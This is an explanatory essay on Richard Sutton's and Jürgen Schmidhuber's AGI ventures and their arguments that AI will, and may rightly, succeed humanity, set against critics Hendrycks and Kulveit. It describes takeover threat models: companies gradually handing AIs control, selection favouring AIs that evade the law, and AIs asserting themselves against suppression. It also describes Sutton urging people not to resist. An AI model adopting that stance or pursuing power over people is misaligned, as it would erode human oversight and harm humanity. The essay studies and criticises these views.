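# Sutton, Schmidhuber and the AGI startups of researchers who welcome AI succession

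## Two researchers, their companies, and what counts as favouring succession

Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber are computer scientists whose work underlies much of modern artificial intelligence. Both have said that AI will surpass humanity and that this is nothing to regret. The change they expect is usually called succession, in which the leading role in the world, and most power and resources, pass from humans to AI. Unlike some others who have defended similar views, Sutton and Schmidhuber have also helped run companies that set out to build general AI, so their opinions about the far future attract more attention than such opinions normally would.

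Sutton was born around 1957 in Toledo, Ohio. Few universities offered computer science degrees when he went to Stanford, so he studied psychology and took computing courses on the side, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton*. He then worked with Andrew Barto, his supervisor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, on the ideas and mathematics that became reinforcement learning, the study of how a machine can learn by trial and error. Their 1998 textbook is still the standard one, and the two shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Sutton moved to the University of Alberta in 2003, and from 2017 he also headed an Edmonton office of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with his colleagues Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. He has never much liked the phrase "artificial intelligence". He sees his subject as the mind in general, human or machine, and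 in 2019 he complained that people picture AI as something alien. This probably affects his view of succession, since someone who thinks human and machine minds are the same kind of thing has less reason to think of machines as invaders.

Schmidhuber, born in Munich in 1963, has spent most of his career at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, and since 2021 has also directed an AI programme at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. His best-known work is the LSTM, a neural network with a form of memory, which he published with Sepp Hochreiter in 1997 and which phone makers later used for speech recognition. He had already written his 1987 diploma thesis on recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself, and he later designed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the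 rewrite will be an improvement. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that had just taken him on as an adviser, overstated his standing in *The Next Frontier* (2026) by describing him as universally recognised as the father of modern AI. The 2018 Turing Award for deep learning went to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and Schmidhuber has long argued that the three failed to credit earlier work, some of it his own.

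### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, unlike a program that does one thing, such as play chess. There is no agreement on exactly what qualifies, and two companies that say they are building AGI may mean quite different machines.

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained mainly to predict text, and its weights normally stay fixed once people start to use it. The model can take new information from a user into account while it remains in the input, but this doesn't change the weights. One exception is the coding tool Cursor, which updates its autocomplete model with batches of data from its users, as Khurram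 Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, pointed out in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

Sutton's complaint about language models is that a system which has stopped learning cannot be a whole mind. In the same interview he called them an amazing scientific breakthrough, and then put fluent language at 20 per cent or a quarter of intelligence. (The figure seems to be a manner of speaking; he gave no way of measuring it.)

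In reinforcement learning nobody shows the machine the right answer. The learner, or agent, acts, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward. It then adjusts its behaviour so as to collect as much reward as it can over time. In the usual notation, the agent at time $t$ tries to maximise the expected value of

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where each $R$ is a reward and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The makers of language models use reinforcement learning too, in a late phase of training. Sutton differs from them over when the learning should happen. He wants the weights to go on changing throughout the system's working life, which the field calls continual learning. He finds the name silly, because to his mind all learning is continual.

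The reward defines the agent's goal, which may differ from what its makers or users intend. Getting an AI system to pursue what they intend is called alignment. One of Sutton's examples of a learning agent is a program that routes packets of data through the internet and gets better with experience. Suppose its engineers reward it for keeping down the average delay of the packets that arrive. The agent may learn to improve its score by dropping every packet with a long way to go, which would earn reward as designed but make the network useless. Engineers could fix this quickly in a router, but the same gap between reward and intention might be much harder to notice and close in an agent as capable as a person.

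### Keen Technologies and Oak Lab

John Carmack, a programmer famous for the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, founded Keen Technologies in 2022. He had been chief technology officer of Oculus, the virtual-reality company that Meta bought in 2014. According to Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in Edmonton, Keen announced its first $20 million in funding in August 2022. The investors included Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, Patrick Collison of Stripe, Tobi Lütke of Shopify, the chip designer Jim Keller and the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Carmack left his consulting job at Meta that December to work on AGI.

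Sutton came later. After Google's parent company closed DeepMind's Edmonton office in January 2023, he first set up a non-profit, Open Mind Research. Golob reported in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research* (2023) that it had a team of three. It was set up to work on the Alberta Plan, the twelve-step research programme that Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski had published the year before. Sutton told Golob that the non-profit's purpose was "to understand intelligence well enough to create it with technology".

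He and Carmack announced their partnership in Edmonton on 25 September 2023. Keen then had five people, according to Snyder (2023), in *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry ‘groupthink’*. Sutton would lead research into the principles of intelligence, and he kept his professorship and his post as Amii's chief scientific adviser. Some web pages call him a co-founder of Keen, which is wrong. The company had existed for about a year, and had its investors' money, before he joined. Those investors were backing Carmack, and their cheques tell us nothing about what they thought of Sutton's views on succession. (Snyder's wording could be taken to put the funding in August 2023, but Amii's announcement gives 2022.)

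Sutton and Carmack described what Keen meant to build much more cautiously than Amii's press release did. The release promised a "genuine AI prototype" by 2030. Sutton, speaking to Snyder, described fundamental algorithms that could feed into an intelligent program by that year. Carmack said the company loosely aimed at a prototype with the general intelligence of a toddler or young child. He admitted that nobody at Keen yet knew which problems they would have to solve to get there, though he thought they were of a kind people could solve.

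Sutton stayed for nearly three years. On 13 July 2026 he and Javed announced that they were leaving Keen to found Oak Lab, as BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported. The parting looks friendly, since Sutton praised Carmack and Keen in a post quoted in Constantin's (2026) *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. He described the new company as taking "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". Both companies bet on reinforcement learning and hold that intelligence comes from experience at run time. Sutton apparently disagrees with Carmack about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He considers the current methods weak and inefficient, and wants to rework them from the bottom up before building anything larger on them.

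Oak Lab is based in Toronto, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet*. It shares its name with OaK (Options and Knowledge), the design in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) for an agent that never stops learning and plans with abstractions it creates. The company eventually wants to build a trillion-parameter agent that can keep learning and planning as events unfold while drawing only 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

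Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, since just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thought it might become possible in five to ten years. Sutton supported this estimate by calculating that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they improve by a factor of about a hundred in ten years, so an agent that needed 2,000 watts today would need 20 by then. The calculation is right for ten years, but five years would bring only a factor of ten. It also assumes that hardware keeps improving at that pace and that such an agent could run on 2,000 watts now, which Javed believes but has not demonstrated.

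Oak Lab appears to have announced no funding, from Sequoia or anyone else. Sutton said during the interview that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing, and Sequoia had already put money into Keen. Javed said that the founders already had most of the first team in mind and would grow slowly to "a handful or two or three", which suggests between five and fifteen people. He said that everyone they hire has to come to see the field as he and Sutton do, and that few researchers so far have. He added that a small new company might try what the large ones will not, because a new kind of learning algorithm will perform worse than the existing kind at first, and a laboratory with a product to sell cannot easily accept that.

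### NNAISENSE and Sakana AI

Schmidhuber's company, NNAISENSE, is older. He founded it in Lugano with colleagues from IDSIA, and the company directory startup.ch lists the founding date as September 2014. Its business was neural networks for inspecting, modelling and controlling industrial processes. Schmidhuber was the chief scientist, and Faustino Gomez was chief executive when the company was sold. A German technology group had invested in the company by December 2018, according to a news item listed on startup.ch.

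On 2 October 2025 ACATIS (2025) announced that it had bought all of NNAISENSE, without publishing the price. ACATIS is a Frankfurt asset manager with about 10 billion euros under management, and it had worked with NNAISENSE for more than ten years, nearly since NNAISENSE was founded. Startup.ch dates its headline about the acquisition 12 November, which is probably why some accounts place the deal in that month. ACATIS wanted NNAISENSE's Large Investing Model, a system that generates plausible scenarios of how markets may move, and NNAISENSE will now develop it exclusively for ACATIS. The headquarters and the researchers stay in Lugano. Because NNAISENSE is now the research arm of an investment firm, it no longer makes much sense to list it among the companies trying to build AGI.

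In its statement, ACATIS credits Schmidhuber with leading the founders and mentions no role for him after the sale. His next move into industry came on 24 September 2026, when Sakana AI appointed him Chief Scientific Advisor. He keeps his existing positions, but will travel to Tokyo regularly and help guide the company's new Recursive Self-Improvement Lab. The lab's stated aim is to start a compounding cycle of discovery in which AI research improves machine intelligence. That aim is much closer to the subject of his 1987 thesis than anything ACATIS bought. However, the post is an advisory one at other people's company, and Schmidhuber does not appear to have founded another of his own.

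### Predicting, approving and pursuing

People who write about Sutton and Schmidhuber often say that they "favour" succession, a word that can cover three attitudes. A person may predict succession, approve of it (say that it is good, or at least not to be feared), or pursue it (work to bring it about). Someone can hold any of these attitudes without the others, and most of the confusion in arguments about the two men comes from switching between these meanings.

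Geoffrey Hinton shows how far prediction and approval can come apart. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He expects machines to become more intelligent than people, and he has called it quite conceivable that humanity is a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. Taken out of context, that sentence could pass for one of Sutton's. But Hinton says it as a warning. He has put the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent, and he wants far more work on preventing it. (Strictly, he gives succession a probability and does not predict it outright, which is one more reason to be careful with the word.)

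Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur who writes about AGI, would welcome succession by some AIs but dreads it by others, so whether he "favours succession" depends on the successor. He would welcome what he calls a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that one would gladly let it decide the future of life in humanity's place. The qualities he asks for include consciousness. He would consider a takeover by an unconscious machine a catastrophe, and he has argued for international coordination on AGI partly because he thinks a careless race might produce such a machine.

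Sutton and Schmidhuber both predict succession and approve of it, at least in the weak sense of seeing nothing to fear. Sutton argues in four steps that power will end up with the most intelligent agents, and he has urged people to prepare for this and not resist it. Schmidhuber told the *Guardian* in May 2023 that the rise of AI is inevitable and should not be feared, and he expects superior machines to be mostly interested in one another.

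It is harder to say whether they also pursue succession. Building AGI is not enough to count as pursuing it. If the pessimists are right, every company that builds AGI risks bringing succession about, including those whose leaders want people to stay in charge, and a definition that covered all of them would be useless. The test should be a company's purpose. Sutton's organisations have said they aim to understand intelligence, build a prototype and make an agent that learns on very little power, and none of these is a plan for handing over the world. Carmack, who led Keen, described its work as a set of unsolved technical problems, and Amii's chief executive went no further than saying that Carmack and Sutton were both optimistic about the future of AI. ACATIS wants better returns for its funds.

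Still, the difference between building AGI and pursuing succession is small in Sutton's case. An engineer who built AGI in the mistaken belief that people would keep control of it would cause succession by accident. Sutton, by contrast, believes that AGI leads to succession, thinks that this is fine, and is trying to build AGI. Even if his motive is simply curiosity about how minds work, as his whole career suggests, he foresees succession and accepts it. That falls short of pursuing it, though the difference may not reassure someone who fears succession.

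In the Sequoia Capital interview, Alfred Lin, one of the hosts, asked Sutton whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right with Oak Lab. Sutton replied that he did not think so at all, and that the world would become more exciting and interesting for humans. This answer is compatible with his earlier support for AI succession, because people could lose the leading role in the world and still live interesting lives in it, much as most people do now without any say in how the great powers behave. Sutton was also talking to potential investors, and Lin agreed with him at once.

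Neither man seems to have called himself a "successionist". Sutton readily uses the noun "succession" for what he expects, while Schmidhuber prefers to talk about the universe evolving towards greater complexity. The label comes mostly from other people, many of them critics, who usually don't say which of the three attitudes they mean.

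## Sutton's argument that AI will succeed humanity

Sutton gave the clearest short statement of his argument in September 2025, when he talked to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025). They spent most of an hour on language models and came to succession only in the last twelve minutes. The argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
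2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will go on to superintelligence, meaning intelligence well beyond any person's.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton called all four steps "clear and sure to happen" and concluded that succession is inevitable. Patel immediately accepted every step and spent the rest of the conversation on whether to welcome succession, so objections to the steps have to come from other sources.

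The conclusion is also milder than most summaries of it. Sutton said that power would pass to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans". At a Toronto conference in June 2023, he had already said that people will inevitably use technology to extend their abilities, according to Rifat in *What is the future of AI alignment?*. If our great-grandchildren ran the world with computers wired into their brains, that would satisfy Sutton's conclusion, but many people would say that humanity had simply carried on. People are frightened by the other possibility, that machines will hold the power themselves, and the four steps don't establish which of the two to expect.

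### Whether anyone could refuse

The lack of a world government matters to the argument because such a government could decide against building superintelligent machines. Without one, if a country holds back, another may build them instead.

But states have given up technologies without a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and largely did so. Sutton could fairly reply that those chemicals had affordable substitutes and that no country could have dominated the others by cheating. He could add that his own research would make a ban much harder to enforce. Inspectors can find a data centre that draws as much power as a city, but if Oak Lab ever gets a trillion-parameter agent to run on 20 watts, they could not rely on power use to find it.

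Sutton treats the absence of central control as a fact about the world, yet he also campaigns to preserve it. *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) reported that in June 2025 he urged an audience at the National University of Singapore to resist calls for such control. He would have no need to resist them if nobody could ever impose it, so he seems to think that humanity could get organised enough to stop or steer AI, and that doing so would be a mistake.

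### Understanding intelligence, and going beyond it

Sutton claims that researchers will figure out intelligence but doesn't say when. He told the Singapore audience that superintelligent agents would take several decades, so slow progress wouldn't count against him. A more interesting objection is that a mind may be too complicated for minds of the same size to understand. Javed, Sutton's partner at Oak Lab, told Sequoia Capital that two equally complex systems cannot model each other.

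Sutton would presumably answer that researchers need to find only the method by which a mind learns, which may be fairly short, and don't need to model everything it knows. He expects one design to produce many minds, each with different knowledge. When Patel pointed out that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, Sutton replied that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding a person, since language is only a thin layer on top. But that layer may contain most of what makes people powerful, in which case researchers who understood squirrels would still have a lot to do.

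The argument may not need this step. The makers of language models have built very capable systems without much idea of how those systems work inside. If someone reached superintelligence in the same way, power could pass to machines that nobody understood. Sutton probably includes the step because he has always wanted to understand the mind.

Machines have already gone beyond human level in board games. AlphaGo beat the best human players of Go, and its successor AlphaZero beat AlphaGo. Sutton pointed out to Patel that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by learning only from its own play, without human knowledge. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a critic of Sutton who shares much of his forecast, adds an argument about hardware. He wrote in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that computer chips run at least a million times faster than neurons, so a machine as clever as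 a person could do 11 days' thinking in a second.

Sutton's own theory of knowledge makes that figure less impressive. He holds that any simulation is tiny compared with the real world, so an agent has to do much of its learning in the real world, where it often has to wait for results. Thinking faster between measurements would not shorten a five-year drug trial, for example.

An AI might get around the delay by working in many places at once. Sutton described to Patel an AI that sends off copies of itself to learn about other subjects and report back. But he warned that the returning knowledge might carry viruses or hidden goals, and that an AI could destroy itself by reading it straight into its mind. So he does see limits on how fast such a mind could grow, though it would be a strange coincidence if those limits fell exactly at the human level.

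### Whether the most intelligent end up in charge

The argument depends mostly on the claim that power goes to the most intelligent. The evidence for this claim comes mainly from comparisons between species. Tigers and gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on us. Hendrycks quotes Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

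A simpler creature can sometimes control a cleverer one. The lancet liver fluke, a parasitic flatworm, infects an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and the fluke can complete its life cycle. Hendrycks uses the fluke to show how ruthless natural selection can be, but it also shows that intelligence doesn't win every contest. Flukes evolved this ability over a very long time rather than working it out, and it gives them no power over anything but ants. Sutton can accept such exceptions because his claim is about who holds most of the power in the long run.

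Human societies are a harder case for Sutton. Few people would say that presidents and billionaires are the cleverest people alive, and many brilliant mathematicians have little power. Among people, power depends on property, law, office, friends and luck as well as intelligence. Sutton could reply that people differ very little in intelligence compared with the gap between a person and a gorilla, and that a big enough gap would outweigh the other factors. He may well be right, but then his claim holds only for large gaps, and AI would first pass through a long stretch of small ones, during which people would still own the machines and write the laws.

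Ownership raises another problem for the claim. Sutton likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Resources help with nearly any goal, so we should expect something very good at achieving goals to collect a lot of resources, but who gains power from them depends on whose goals it serves. An AI that is brilliant at making money for a bank makes the bank rich, and if it did this forever, power would pass to the bank's owners. For this to lead to succession, the AI would have to either stop serving its owners or take over so many of their decisions that they own it in name only.

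Hendrycks supplies the missing mechanism. In his account, companies hand work to AI because it is cheaper, and at first they check the results. After months without a serious mistake, the checks start to look like a waste of money. The companies then give the AI vaguer instructions, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose to their competitors. Nobody decides to give up control, and this can happen even if AI isn't the most intelligent thing in the world, as long as relying on it is the most profitable option.

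At the Toronto conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected to the common fear that smarter beings will exterminate less smart ones, saying that history contains virtually no instances of this. His claim seems too strong, since the people who settled New Zealand hunted the moa to extinction within a couple of centuries, though he may have meant deliberate extermination. In any case, Sutton's argument requires only that the more intelligent take charge. Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas and said that he aimed to find approaches that avoid dominance. That aim is hard to reconcile with his argument, because if the most intelligent inevitably end up with the power, they will decide whether to use it kindly.

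### Inevitable, or only likely

Even if all four steps are plausible, it doesn't follow that their combination is certain. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66.$$

To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, one would have to be almost 99 per cent sure of each step. These numbers are only an illustration, and the conclusion could be true for other reasons even if one of the steps failed. But Sutton gives no reason for that much confidence, and when speaking with Patel he softened "inevitable" to "sort of inevitable" within a minute.

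The phrase "over time" helps Sutton's argument less than it seems to. With no deadline, researchers have unlimited time to understand intelligence and surpass it, but the longer they take, the longer the world has to go without any authority or treaty capable of stopping them. Disunity is very likely to last a few decades, but predicting that it will last several centuries is much riskier.

Sutton also calls more than one thing "inevitable". BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he used the word for human-like AI at a conference in Edmonton in 2025. In Singapore he used it for AI as the next step in the development of the universe. Neither is the same as a transfer of power, since someone could believe in human-like AI and still expect people to keep control of it. The abstract of a talk by Sutton, in *The future of AI*,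 claims only that AI "can be viewed as" the inevitable next step. That makes it one way of looking at the matter, which is a weaker claim than people usually mean by inevitability.

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces claims of this kind from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. It argues that Suleyman avoids giving the cosmos a purpose only by treating technology as if it had a fate of its own. This criticism applies to Sutton's talk of the universe's next step, since he never explains why the universe would move in one direction. It doesn't affect his four-step argument, which is about governments, researchers and power. The panel at the Toronto session also agreed that history is full of unforeseen downturns and that individual decisions can matter.

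A belief in inevitability can also help to make itself true. Two physicists at MIT, Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, modelled a conflict between people who want to stop AI from replacing humans and people who would let it happen. Each member of the resisting side can pay a cost $c$ to join a larger coalition, which raises the chance of winning from $q_0$ to $q_1$. Winning brings the member a benefit $b$ in every later period, discounted at a rate $r$. Comparing the payoffs in the model, a rational member joins only if

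$$(q_1 - q_0)\,\frac{b}{e^r - 1} > c.$$

Anyone who thinks the machines will win regardless puts $q_1$ and $q_0$ both near zero, and anyone who thinks little will be lost if they win puts $b$ near zero, so neither takes part. Sutton encourages both beliefs. Park and Tegmark count defeatism and complacency among the causes of disunity in such a movement. Their model doesn't show that Sutton is wrong, and it assumes two camps with opposed interests, which he would deny. But the inequality does show that believing his forecast can help make it come true, unlike believing a forecast of an eclipse.

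### The universe's point of view

Sutton separates the question of whether succession will happen from whether it would be good. He told Patel that the outcomes could be good, less good or bad, but he encouraged people to think positively about succession. This is partly because people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thinks building a mind would be a great success in that effort. He also asked Patel to step back from being human and consider succession from the point of view of the universe.

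Sutton said the history of the universe has four great stages. First there was dust, which formed stars. The stars made planets on which life could arise, and life is now producing designed things. He calls plants, animals and people replicators because they can make more of their own kind without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. A designed mind would be one that somebody understood and could therefore change on purpose, and it could design further minds. Sutton thinks people should be proud to have started this.

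The contrast between replication and design is less sharp than Sutton makes it. His agents would learn most of what they know for themselves. Their makers would understand the learning method but not necessarily the mind it produced, and parents are in much the same position. Hendrycks observes that AI researchers used to talk about "designing" AIs and now talk about "steering" them. Designed minds would also replicate, apparently faster than people do. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that once we have intelligent robots, we will simply copy them and let the copies continue learning.

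More importantly, the latest stage is not the best just because it comes last. Cancer, for example, appeared after healthy cells. Hendrycks complains that a group of thinkers including Sutton and Schmidhuber seem to confuse evolution with progress and goodness, and to welcome whatever evolution is tending towards. He quotes Sutton as saying that superhuman AI will be "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". If that were literally true, succession could not be good, but in Singapore Sutton called the outcome an "unalloyed good".

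### AI as humanity's children

Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as part of humanity. We could call them our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or we could say that they are not us and be horrified. He said he found it strange that something people feel so strongly about is a matter of choice.

The comparison of AI to children is old. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit quotes a passage in which the roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children". Kulveit also quotes Sutton as saying that we guide and teach our children, and don't treat them "as machines that must be controlled". The comparison makes it easier to imagine being fond of a successor. But parents have good evidence about how children usually turn out, because babies share a great deal of human nature and there have been billions of them. We have no such evidence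 about superintelligent machines.

Patel first objected that kinship is a weak reason to welcome successors. Nazis were human, he said, but we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. Sutton replied that most people have no influence over what happens and don't decide, for example, who controls the atom bombs. He added that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad.

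Sutton had made a similar argument in an interview with Daniel Faggella titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes the opposite view of humanity as a whole, describing it as having largely been "in the driver's seat" in setting its own goals. That is compatible with the fact that no individual steers the world. A Russian peasant in 1900 had no say in what the tsar did, but the tsar was a human who needed food, soldiers and taxes from other humans, which put some limit on how far he could ignore them. Succession might remove that limit, a possibility that Sutton's point about most people already being powerless doesn't address.

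Patel then brought up Russia himself, saying that someone living under the tsar might have wanted change but should have asked what kind before signing up to the Bolshevik Revolution. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled because we were here first, and he called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. He thought people would do better to work on their own lives and families. This is sensible advice for most of us, but it is less convincing from someone trying to build a new kind of mind, since few things could have more effect on everybody else's future.

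In his last attempt, Patel used the comparison with children to make his own case. He said good parents don't plan their children's careers but do try to give them robust values, so that a child who ends up with power will use it decently, and that perhaps we should do the same with AI. Sutton first asked whether there are any universal values that we can all agree on. Patel said there probably weren't, but that parents manage to teach honesty all the same. Sutton then partly accepted the idea, restating it as teaching general principles, and added the condition that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people.

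If he means this condition seriously, it is the most important thing he said in the interview, and it fits badly with the rest, because an inevitable event will happen whether or not people agree to it. The two could be reconciled if succession came about through a huge number of small, voluntary choices, as people let AI do more and more for them. But Hendrycks describes almost exactly this process, and in his account companies hand over control because they'll go under if they don't, which few people would call voluntary in the sense that matters here. Kulveit writes more bluntly that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways of bringing succession about are force and trickery.

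### Two critics

Hendrycks agrees with Sutton that AI will probably outstrip humans in every kind of thinking, and that people could lose control of the future as a result. He thinks this would be a catastrophe. His argument starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin laid down for natural selection:

- Individuals vary.
- Later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Some variants spread faster than others.

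AI development meets all three conditions without genes, because companies build many different AIs, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever works best. Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs whose behaviour spreads them to the detriment of others, whatever they intend. One of his examples compares an AI whose instructions forbid it to break the law with one whose instructions only tell it not to get caught. The second has more options, so on average it will do better and more companies will copy it.

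One weakness is that people do much of the selecting, and buyers might prefer honest AIs. Hendrycks replies that buyers can only select for what they can see, so an AI that just seems useful may sell as well as one that is. Sutton's answer would be cooperation. He wants a world in which it makes sense for AIs to cooperate, and he told the Singapore audience that we should change the world AIs live in, not the AIs. This could work as long as AIs have something to gain from us. Selfish people cooperate partly because they depend on other people, and Hendrycks doubts that AIs would depend on us indefinitely.

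For readers who care only about the successors, Hendrycks also argues that evolution produces arms races, which waste resources and cause suffering, so a world of AIs locked in permanent conflict would be bad for the AIs too. And if what matters is the far future of the universe, there is no hurry. He reckons that slowing down would mean losing at worst a few colonised galaxies a year, which is trivial next to the risk of ruining everything by rushing. This seems to me the best reply to Sutton's cosmic point of view, because it supports caution even if we accept that view.

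Kulveit asks why an idea like successionism would spread, whether or not it is true. He argues that it relieves an uncomfortable tension. People who build AI want to think of themselves as good, but many of them also know the arguments that AI could be disastrous. A story in which replacing humanity is noble, or at least inevitable, lets them keep thinking of themselves as good despite those arguments. Kulveit doesn't claim that this explanation refutes successionism.

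The explanation may not even fit Sutton, since it works best for people who believe in the danger and feel bad about it, and he shows little sign of either. In a speech in Shanghai in September 2025, he said that certain organisations and people stoke the fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). His argument also appeals to people's motives, and it tells us just as little about whether the fear is justified.

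Kulveit's direct arguments, which he puts in an appendix, are more damaging. He accuses successionists of switching between two claims. When challenged, they say that some form of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable. At other times they talk as if the forms we are likely to get without intervention will be good. Sutton does something like this. He admitted to Patel that there could be bad outcomes, but three months earlier in Singapore he had called the result an unalloyed good without mentioning any. Kulveit also argues that people could become much wiser, individually and together, and would then be better placed to decide whether to hand over. Since a handover might be irreversible and a delay is not, this is a strong reason to wait. Sutton would probably answer that nobody can make everyone wait, which returns to the first of his four steps.

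### From "successors" to "I don't think that's true at all"

Sutton's tone has varied since 2023. In Toronto that June, he argued that we might regard some AIs (though not things like self-driving cars) as citizens rather than tools, and that it would be wrong to keep powerful AIs as slaves. He suggested that if people suppressed them, these AIs might eventually assert their place as our "successors", and that people should not resist their rise. Two weeks later he gave a keynote called "AI Succession". By the time he spoke to Patel, he was mentioning augmented humans, bad outcomes and consent.

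The difference between the two probably reflects the setting, since he makes his boldest claims in lectures and adds qualifications when an interviewer pushes him. He doesn't seem to have mellowed, because the Singapore lecture, given between the two, is as enthusiastic as anything he said in 2023.

When Alfred Lin asked him in 2026 whether humans would become irrelevant, Sutton said, "I don't think that's true at all." This fits his earlier statements if "irrelevant" means having nothing worthwhile to do. If it means having no influence on what happens, his answer conflicts with them, at least for people who don't augment themselves. He believes that resources and power go to the most intelligent, and he doesn't expect unaugmented humans to be the most intelligent.

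He could reasonably reply that Lin asked about the success of one company, perhaps ten years away, whereas the argument about power concerns the long run. But "at all" is a strong phrase, and someone who heard only this answer would not guess that he expects humanity to lose its leading position.

Sutton's words clearly show the first of the three attitudes, predicting succession, and he predicts it with more confidence than his argument justifies. They also indicate that he approves of it. His approval is unusual in how few conditions he places on the successor. Faggella would welcome only a conscious and morally valuable successor, while Sutton encourages people to feel positive before anyone knows what the successor will be like.

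Sutton's statements don't show him pursuing succession, and his remark that it is aggressive to dictate the future is evidence that he isn't. However, he does more than approve of succession, because he also tells people not to resist it. If enough of the people who could hinder it listened, succession would become more likely even if he never built anything.

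## Schmidhuber's argument that superior machines will leave people alone

Schmidhuber makes much the same forecast as Sutton and has made it for longer. As a teenager in the 1970s, he told his mother that he would build a machine far smarter than himself. Sutton mostly asks people to be proud of their successors. Schmidhuber also wants this, but puts more effort into reassuring people about what will happen to them. He thinks the machines will find better things to do elsewhere and will have no reason to bother people.

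### A new form of life

In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, from April 2017, Schmidhuber said that "we will no longer occupy the summit of creation". He thought people should be delighted to take part in the universe's next step towards greater complexity. Two months later, in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he expected AI to match human intelligence within a few decades and overtake it very soon afterwards. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, November 2024), he considered the change bigger than an industrial revolution and likened it to the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago, when chemistry became biology.

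He means this fairly literally, as he explained to Tian (2024) in *Jürgen Schmidhuber*. A 3D printer can print some of its own parts, but it can't copy itself completely. Other machines have to mine and refine the raw materials and assemble the parts, and people have to manage the work and repair whatever breaks. Schmidhuber expects that a society of robots will eventually do all of this without people. It could then copy itself and improve the copies, which is roughly what living things do. The owners of such machines would become very rich, so he expects enormous commercial pressure to build them.

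Most of the growth would happen in space, which is hostile to people but not to suitably designed robots. Schmidhuber doesn't think people will be able to follow the robots as they spread. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) describes robot factories spreading from the asteroid belt through the whole galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, and through the rest of the reachable universe within tens of billions. (The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so the robots would have to average a large fraction of the speed of light, including stops to build more robots.)

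### The Omega point

Schmidhuber dates the turning point to about 2040. He calls it Omega, a name he took from the French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and he likes the name partly because it sounds a bit like "Oh my God". He gets the date from a pattern that he noticed in 2014. Take the age of the universe, divide it by four, and keep dividing by four:

$$T_n = \frac{13.8 \text{ billion years}}{4^n}$$

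Each $T_n$ is a length of time before Omega, and Schmidhuber finds an event that mattered greatly to humans at each of these points.

| Time before Omega | Event |
|---|---|
| 3.5 billion years | Life |
| 900 million years | Animal-like life that moves |
| 220 million years | Mammals |
| 55 million years | Primates |
| 13 million years | Hominids |
| 3.5 million years | Stone tools |
| 800,000 years | Controlled fire |
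| 200,000 years | Anatomically modern humans |
| 50,000 years | Behaviourally modern humans |
| 13,000 years | Farming and settlements |
| 3,300 years | Iron Age population growth |
| 800 years | Guns and rockets in China |
| 200 years | The industrial revolution |
| 50 years | The end of the Cold War, the World Wide Web, modern AI |
| 13 years | Cheap AI with the power of a human brain (forecast) |

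He says most of the dates are accurate to within 10 per cent. He also tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions, but found that only quarters worked, and he doesn't know why.

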